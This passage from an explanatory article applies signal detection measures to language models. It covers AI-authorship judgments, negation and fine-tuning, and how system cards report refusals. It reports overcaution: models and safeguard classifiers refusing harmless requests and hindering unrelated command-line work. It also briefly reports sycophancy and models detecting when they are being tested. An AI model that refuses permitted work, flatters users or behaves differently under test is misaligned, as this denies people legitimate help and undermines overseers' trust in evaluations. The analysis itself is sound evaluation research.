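The wording of the prompt mattered nearly as much as post-training. Across three prompts, the average change was −0.29 (−0.54 to −0.03), but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with every prompt. When the question came before the text, the average fell by a similar amount, but OLMo 3 improved by 0.38 and the overall change was no longer significant. The evidence supports a decline on average, but it is of little use for predicting how a particular model will change.

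In 23 of the 36 combinations of model version and text set, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the d′ values describe preferences that rarely affected the answer. Both versions' answers varied from text to text in only three comparisons, and d′ fell in all three, by 0.45 to 0.95.

Labelled examples in the prompt helped more here than on the logic problems. Sixteen examples reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbooks, so they improved the ranking of the texts and did not just move the threshold. But the post-trained models still scored lower than their base versions in all five comparisons.

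Other researchers can't repeat these tests on the same texts because the students have not yet agreed to have their messages published, the newspaper segments are confidential, and the textbook summaries are under copyright. The newspaper segments also come from only 14 articles, so the intervals for that set are probably too narrow.

The result may not apply to larger models either. In a pilot test, Laubrock asked four commercial models about the same kind of chat messages. None of them identified more than 16% of the AI messages as AI with any prompt, even though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written them. The AUC of the confidence ratings ranged from .69 to .90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from .53 to .73 for GPT-5.4. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini it was only .20 to .34, which means that its ratings put the messages mostly in the wrong order. Claude's low detection rate therefore seems to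 come mainly from a misplaced threshold.

### Telling a model how common AI texts are

In theory, telling a model how common signal cases are should move only its criterion. Laubrock tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were written by AI.

An ideal judge would combine the stated share p with the evidence from the text:

log-odds of AI = ln[p/(1 − p)] + evidence from the text

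Going from 20% to 80% raises the first term from −1.39 to +1.39. The log-odds therefore rise by 2.77 for every text, so the texts keep their order.

The models' behaviour was close to this, with exceptions. Between the 20% and 80% prompts, the criterion, c, changed by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14. Whenever the criterion moved, it moved towards "AI". In a third of the 72 comparisons it did not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer with both prompts. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough to measure the criterion properly, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ shifted reliably in three.

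The 0.14 is an average of absolute changes, so sampling error alone would make it larger than zero. Increases and decreases almost cancelled out, but 28 of the 72 intervals for the change in d′ excluded zero, which is too many for chance. Unequal spreads can't be the reason, because Laubrock's d′ comes from the AUC, so the stated share must have changed the order of some texts. Unequal spreads might explain the result in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, a study of airport screeners. When the screeners followed an instruction to report suspicious bags more readily, d′ fell, but a measure that allows for unequal spreads did not change significantly.

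That fits how the margins moved. In the base models, they rose by 0.18 to 1.40, much less than the ideal 2.77, and by nearly the same amount for every text. People also tend to adjust too little. In all five conditions of *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, participants moved their criteria less than an ideal observer would. After post-training, the margins rose too much in five of the six models, by 3.67 to 10.93, and the rise differed considerably from text to text, which can change how the texts rank.

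Some of that overreaction occurred because the post-trained models had larger margins in general. Wording also mattered. Post-trained Gemma 3 4B's margins rose by 5.61 instead of 10.65 when the sentence gave the same information with the human share first.

### Negated statements: the opposite result

Laubrock repeated the analysis with public data, using statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." There were 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement. The models had to answer True or False, with True as the positive response. In all six base models, a probe separated true from false statements perfectly.

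Some base models gave much worse answers. Apertus had a d′ of −0.88 and OLMo 2 had a d′ of 0.80, and both answered False almost every time. This resembles Qwen3-0.6B's constant yes, but a better threshold would have helped these models much less. If the spreads are equal, the best possible threshold would give OLMo 2 an accuracy of about 66%, and no threshold would lift Apertus above 50%.

Supervised fine-tuning raised d′ to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the highest value the test allows, in Apertus. Gemma 3 also improved a great deal, although its base versions rarely gave either answer word. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 had perfect scores before post-training. Qwen3 kept its score, and OLMo 3 fell to 3.80.

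The base models may have ignored the word "not". When Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones, the probe ranked false statements above true ones in both Apertus and OLMo 2. It had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together, and a negated statement is true when they don't. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

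Post-training changed little on a set of varied facts without negation. The base models' answers were already close to what a probe could achieve (for OLMo 2, d′ was 1.79 for the answers and 2.15 for the probe), so better use of the information in the models could not have improved them much.

### Where in the prompt the change lay

Researchers use activation patching to find which activations cause a difference in a model's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with Rome and "The Louvre is in" with Paris. A researcher saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then uses them to overwrite some of its activations on the Colosseum prompt. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the overwritten activations carried information about the landmark. Laubrock kept the prompt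 the same and copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of one model, a variant that *Weight Patching* (2026) also describes. This works because the fine-tuned version starts from the base version's weights.

Laubrock's prompt presented the text, then the question and the cue "Answer:". When activations were copied between the base and fine-tuned versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 at layer 16 of 32, copying those for the text made almost no difference to either version. Copying those for everything after the text transferred the whole effect of fine-tuning. On the textbooks, this lowered the Apertus base model's d′ from 0.43 to −0.42 and raised the fine-tuned model's from −0.04 to 0.41.

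This suggests that fine-tuning changed how the models used the text to answer the question, but not how they represented it. Probe results also support this interpretation. Probes trained on one version of a model worked almost as well on the other when they used activations at the text, but much less well when they used activations at the position where the answer begins, especially in later layers.

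The division is less clear in the first half of the network. In Apertus, the text's activations accounted for 22% to 46% of the drop at layers 2 to 12, though in OLMo 2 they accounted for none of it at any layer. For the negated statements, however, copying only the statement's activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 at layer 12 reproduced 82% of the repair in the base model, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated sentence. In Apertus, the statement's activations never accounted for more than 23% of the repair.

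Patching late in a network can also mislead about where a change began. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation in a late layer already contains the results of earlier ones. By layer 16, the positions after the text have been drawing on it for many layers. Laubrock also built hybrids with the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other, a method called model stitching. On the textbooks, Apertus had a d′ of 0.59 with its first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, and −0.50 with the first 8 from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base. The early layers' weights therefore had a large effect, even though the difference showed up later in the prompt. But both hybrids fell outside the range between the two original models, so combining the versions has effects of its own.

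Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time also generally can't establish whether an effect would stay the same if another part of the network changed too. When they tested this directly on two connected parts of GPT-2 small, the effect changed by only 2.62% in the median run. In Laubrock's case, however, when the question came before the text, the effects of patching the separate parts of the prompt did not add up to the effect of patching all of it.

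Research on other behaviours has also found that post-training strengthens existing mechanisms. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that post-training left the components that retrieve an answer almost unchanged, but more than doubled the effect of the ten strongest early components that carry a user's stated opinion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could already detect in base models whether a prompt was a test. Post-training strengthened that signal more than it strengthened the signal's link to what the models wrote.

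### Two thousand labels

Differences in the fine-tuning data may explain why post-training helped with negation but harmed the judgments of authorship. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. A sample of Apertus's data showed the same contrast. The search relied on text patterns, so it could have missed requests with unusual wording.

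Laubrock tested the idea directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, adding 1,994 authorship questions about German news articles in some runs. The labels were correct, random or stereotyped. Under the stereotyped labelling, the more formal half of the human texts and the more formal half of the AI texts were marked "AI", so half the labels were correct. The table gives the d′ of the answers, averaged over three runs.

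| Test texts | No added questions | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbooks | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Correct labels produced very large gains in discrimination, including on the newspaper segments and textbooks, whose AI texts came from other models. Adding the same articles with a question about their topic instead of a label did not have this effect, so the gains came from the labels rather than from practice at answering questions about a text. The gains also carried over more broadly than those from label training for tool use, which did not extend to other tests in Dong and colleagues' study.

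Training on the same correct labels pushed the models' answers on the chats below chance. The probe for the chats still had a d′ of 1.32 in these models, close to its 1.42 in the base model, so the information was still there. The models had apparently learned to use cues that identify AI-written news articles, and these cues indicate the opposite in chat messages. To check this, Laubrock trained a probe on news articles in the base model and applied it to each chat. Its scores correlated at .68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at .04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers that used only the words of the articles also ranked the chats in reverse, which shows that the reversal comes from the texts themselves.

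The stereotyped labels mostly had the effects their content would predict. They helped on the textbooks, where AI texts really were more formal than human ones. On the newspaper segments and chats, where AI texts were less formal, d′ was lower than with random labels, but sampling error could explain the difference. The labels were also related to article length and topic, so the models may have learned more than formality from them.

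The experiment shows that a small amount of training data can determine the direction in which a model uses its evidence, but it does not explain the original decline. OLMo 2's official fine-tuning lowered d′ to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbooks, while fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone left d′ close to its starting value. Those conversations were about 2% of the official data, and Laubrock trained only a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning on a larger share of the data, with selected parts left out, could show which examples caused the decline.

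## What a safety claim needs to show

A company can make a model safer by shifting its criterion, without making it better at recognising harm. When harmful requests are dangerous enough, catching more of them can justify extra refusals of harmless ones, just as Zhou's earthquake model had to label more buildings unsafe. A company that claims better discrimination needs to report hit and false-alarm rates, or an ROC curve. If it claims a better threshold, it also needs some estimate of how common harmful requests are and how much harm each kind of error does.

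### Where the threshold should sit

Suppose a request produces evidence x, and a share p of all requests are harmful. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

p × f(x | harmful) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × f(x | harmless) × cost of a false alarm

where f is the height of each evidence distribution at x. The ratio of the two heights is called the likelihood ratio, and the model should refuse whenever it exceeds

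β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Since d′ does not appear in this formula, a developer can have good reasons to move the threshold while discrimination stays the same. d′ does affect where β* falls on the evidence scale. In the equal-variance model the best criterion is

c* = ln(β*)/d′

If half of the requests are harmful and both errors are equally bad, β* is 1 and c* is 0. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, c* is 0 only when a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

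### The price of catching 70 more

In this example, a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and uses a model with a d′ of 3.34. The table compares two ways of catching 70 more of the harmful requests.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | .90 | .02 | 3.34 | +0.39 | 900 | 19,980 |
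| Lower threshold | .97 | .073 | 3.33 | −0.21 | 970 | 72,927 |
| Better discrimination | .97 | .02 | 3.93 | +0.09 | 970 | 19,980 |

Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse about 53,000 more harmless requests, or 756 for each additional harmful request it refuses. Raising d′ by 0.6 makes it refuse the same number of additional harmful requests, 70, without refusing any more harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, lowering the threshold would look like a small improvement, with accuracy rising from 94% to 95%.

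Whether the lower threshold is worth it depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The starting threshold is best if a miss is about 276 times as bad, and the lower one is best if it is about 2,000 times as bad. At a ratio of 756 the two are equally good, and a threshold between them beats both. A ratio of 2,000 is surely too low for help with a mass-casualty weapon and probably far too high for a request to write an insulting poem. A single threshold for every kind of harm, or a single d′ and c averaged over all of them, is therefore hard to defend.

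Companies move their thresholds for reasons that fit the formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, explains that Fable's classifiers, the programs that screen exchanges with the model, will continue to block some harmless uses. Anthropic's reason is that the model has become better at cyberattacks, which makes a missed harmful use more damaging.

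A company can also reduce the harm from false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 were triggered, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. A user who gets a slightly worse answer loses less than one who gets none, so β* is lower and a more cautious threshold makes sense. However, the weaker model then has to withstand the suspicious requests.

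The share of harmful requests matters as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model so that OpenAI can make its refusals more conservative for users flagged as potentially high-risk. Suppose one in ten requests from such users is harmful, instead of one in 1,000. β* then falls by a factor of 111. If the starting point in the table was right for everyone else, the right threshold for flagged users catches 99.6% of harmful requests and refuses 26% of harmless ones. That would be a terrible setting for the general public. (OpenAI also widened the range of risks covered for these users, which changes what counts as a signal case as well as the threshold.)

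### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which it publishes its tests of new models, often report both error rates. For its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave Claude Code, its programming agent, 61 malicious requests, such as creating malware, and 61 that were harmless or had both good and bad uses, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each request ten times. The last two columns are calculated from its figures, with refusal as the positive response and every failure to help counted as a refusal.

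| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests helped | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 4.14 | +0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 2.81 | −0.03 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 3.98 | +0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 4.16 | +0.83 |

Sonnet 5 refused the most malicious requests and would look safest on a test containing only such requests, yet it has by far the lowest d′. If spreads are equal, Opus 5 could match Sonnet 5's 92.4% refusal rate on malicious requests by lowering its threshold, and would then refuse about 0.3% of the permitted requests instead of Sonnet 5's 8.5%. In Sonnet 5's card, Anthropic reports that the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refuses more.

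The differences among the other three models mean very little. A success rate of 99.82% is about one failure in the whole test, and a second failure would have given Opus 5 the same rate as Mythos 5. Ten runs of one prompt are not ten independent cases. If a prompt always gets the same result, Sonnet's 8.5% comes from about five prompts. Both sets concern computer security, but their prompts are not matched in pairs like those in XSTest.

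Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, it helped with permitted security tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often. A higher threshold for refusing would produce both changes. But if the test resembled the July one, Opus 5's score left room for a gain of at most 0.2 percentage points on permitted tasks. Nearly all of the visible change would then be fewer refusals of malicious tasks, and it would be very hard to tell whether discrimination had also fallen.

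Other tests in the July card are less informative. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of 112 malicious computer-use tasks, up from 81.70% for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic reports no harmless tasks for comparison. If Opus 4.8 refused 2% of comparable harmless tasks, a threshold shift large enough to explain the gain would have raised that to about 8%. The election test has 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, but Opus 5 refused every harmful one and only 0.17% of the harmless ones. All five models tested scored at least 99.33% on the harmful prompts, so the test has almost no room to show a change in either measure.

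### When the two rates count different things

For ordinary chat, Anthropic reports the share of harmful requests that get a harmless response and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A harmless response can be safe advice as well as a refusal. Counting safe advice as harmless avoids the problem that Gupta and Tanwisuth had with safe help, but the two figures no longer describe the same yes/no response, so a d′ calculated from them is only a rough guide.

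With that caution, the figures can still be used to weigh a safety gain against the extra refusals that come with it. In questions about disordered eating, moving Sonnet 5 from the bare model to the claude.ai website, which adds a system prompt, raised harmless responses to harmful requests from 97.07% to 99.55% and refusals of harmless requests from 0.09% to 0.31%. If one such request in 1,000 were harmful, a million requests would include about 25 more safe responses to harmful requests and 2,200 more refusals of harmless ones. That is about 90 extra refusals for each extra safe response, far fewer than the 756 in the invented example, though the sampling error on such small refusal rates is large.

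Averages over many kinds of harm can mislead too. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 97.84% harmless responses and 0.06% over-refusal for that model, against 99.27% and 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. Treated as hit and false-alarm rates, these figures imply that c rose from about 0 in Opus 4.6 to 0.61 in Mythos Preview, and d′ from 4.89 to 5.26. The rise in c looks like a general move towards permissiveness, but almost all of the drop in harmless responses came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. Lowering the threshold for every kind of request would therefore be the wrong correction.

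OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra is better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. This is the right kind of claim, because a threshold shift alone can't improve both. OpenAI's measures also give credit for safe partial help and penalise needless caveats, so they can't be converted directly into d′ and c. Improvement on both is still good evidence of better judgment.

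The choice of test cases weakens the comparison somewhat. OpenAI built its main set of challenging prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly. If the chart uses similar cases, a new model would look better than the old ones even if it made just as many mistakes overall, because the cases were selected for the old models' mistakes. A fair comparison needs a fresh sample chosen without regard to any model's performance.

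OpenAI also reports a one-sided result: Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.) If a threshold shift alone explained this, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have risen to about 12%. OpenAI would probably have noticed such a rise, and the chart is evidence against it, but we would need refusal rates on harmless security requests to be sure.

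### Users who are right

Tests of sycophancy are further from what d′ requires. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) explains that Anthropic scores sycophancy from 1 to 10 with an automated audit tool, Petri 2.0, and that the score combines how often the behaviour occurs with how severe it is. Nobody can recover a hit rate and a false-alarm rate from that score. Anthropic does seem to watch for the opposite error, needless disagreement. Its card for Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy but adds a qualification about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests this error.

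A sycophancy test needs to include some users who are right, as dual-stance tests do, but that may not be enough. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell sycophantic replies from candid ones in Llama-3.1-8B. In 29% of their candid examples, the user was right and the model agreed. A probe that detects only agreement would get these wrong but the other 71% right. On a test with that mix, its AUC would be .71 + ½ × .29, or .855, which many readers would take as evidence of a good sycophancy detector. Reporting the results separately for correct and mistaken users would show that the probe mistakes candid agreement for sycophancy.

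The factual honesty tests in Anthropic's cards come closer to what a safety claim needs to show, because they cover both right and wrong answers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the extra answers were right a little less than half the time. This looks like a lower threshold for answering.

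The best-designed two-sided test in the July card is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which measures social bias. Its questions, such as which of two people was forgetful, come in matched versions: an ambiguous one, where "unknown" is the right answer, and a clear one, where an added sentence gives the answer and "unknown" is wrong. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score rose from 72.1% to 81.6% on the clear versions and from 99.9% to 100% on the ambiguous ones. If most errors on the clear versions were "unknown", a stricter threshold for saying "unknown" could have produced the gain there, but it should also have lowered the ambiguous score to about 99.7%. The slight rise instead favours a real gain in discrimination, although differences of a few tenths of a point so close to 100% are weak evidence.

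### Why a good AUC is not enough

AUC would remove many of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on the threshold, but for the same reason it can't show how a system will behave once someone has chosen one. Bajwa and Poesio use it as their main measure for probes, arguing that ranking is what matters in monitoring. That holds if reviewers read the 100 most suspicious conversations each day, but not if a model must decide on its own whether to refuse.

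A deployed system often has to run at a very low false-alarm rate. In the example with a million requests, a rate of 0.1% still means refusing 999 harmless requests, about as many as the harmful ones. AUC averages over all false-alarm rates, most of which no company would accept. The table shows three invented detectors with the same AUC. They differ only in how widely the evidence for harmful requests is spread, with the spread for harmless requests set at 1.

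| Spread for harmful requests | AUC | Hit rate at 7.3% false alarms | Hit rate at 2% | Hit rate at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | .991 | .99 | .88 | .18 |
| 1 | .991 | .97 | .90 | .60 |
| 2 | .991 | .97 | .95 | .86 |

The three perform almost equally well at a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, but at 0.1% the third catches almost five times as many harmful requests as the first. A developer should therefore report the hit rate at the false-alarm rate the system will have in use. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes thousands of harmless test cases.

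### Thresholds that don't carry over

A threshold chosen on one group of requests can fail on another even when discrimination is identical. Suppose a company sets its threshold on ordinary users and gets the starting hit rate of .90 and false-alarm rate of .02. It then offers the model to security engineers, whose harmful and harmless requests both look one standard deviation more alarming. d′ and AUC do not change, but the hit rate rises to .99 and the false-alarm rate to .15, so the model refuses about one in seven of the engineers' legitimate requests.

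Something like this seems to have happened with Fable 5.1. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one table. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with cyberattacks. The two models share the same weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well. Few companies report the performance lost to false alarms this directly. However, this result covers only command-line tasks, and the safeguards may have almost no effect on users who never open a command line.

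Bajwa and Poesio warn that probes have the same problem, since no threshold is comparable between the kind of data a probe was trained on and new kinds. Similarly, Moon's confidence threshold worked on common trivia but failed on obscure facts.

Steering adds a second setting that may not carry over, which is its strength. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, built a benchmark around this. For each steering method, they tried several strengths on data set aside for the purpose, kept the one that worked best across datasets, and did not adjust it again. A method then had to pass three gates:

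1. It changes the intended behaviour on ordinary prompts.
2. It does not damage general abilities such as reading comprehension.
3. It keeps working when the prompt changes, for instance when it assigns the model a role, uses a different template, or arrives translated or encoded.

The tests covered four methods on six small and fairly old open models. Contrastive activation addition, the method Farina and colleagues used on X-rays, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's control score on hallucination questions from .59 to .78. At the same steering strength, the score fell to .67 with a role-playing prompt and .72 with a reworded template. If the unsteered model still scored .59 with the role-playing prompt, that prompt removed more than half of the benefit. Gemma-7B's score fell less, from .80 to .75 with the role-playing prompt and .78 with the reworded template. Another method, based on principal components,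 cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on the same questions from .58 to .28 even with the original prompt.

This is a more realistic test than choosing the best strength for each dataset, as many steering studies do. But fixing the strength doesn't fix the false-alarm rate. The refusal task scores whether steering moves the model towards the intended answer, and the second gate tests general knowledge and reading, so a vector that made the model refuse harmless requests too could pass both. The test would measure discrimination at a fixed setting if it added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and reported the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests under each kind of stress.

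After release, a company can estimate its system's false-alarm rate without labelling any requests. When harmful requests are rare, this rate is almost the same as the share of all traffic that the system refuses. At the starting point in the example, the two are 2% and 2.09%. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so the false-alarm rate per session was at most about 5% if few sessions were harmful. The company can't estimate the hit rate this way, because 20,880 refusals look much the same in the logs whether 900 or 500 of the requests were harmful. It has to keep testing with harmful requests of its own.
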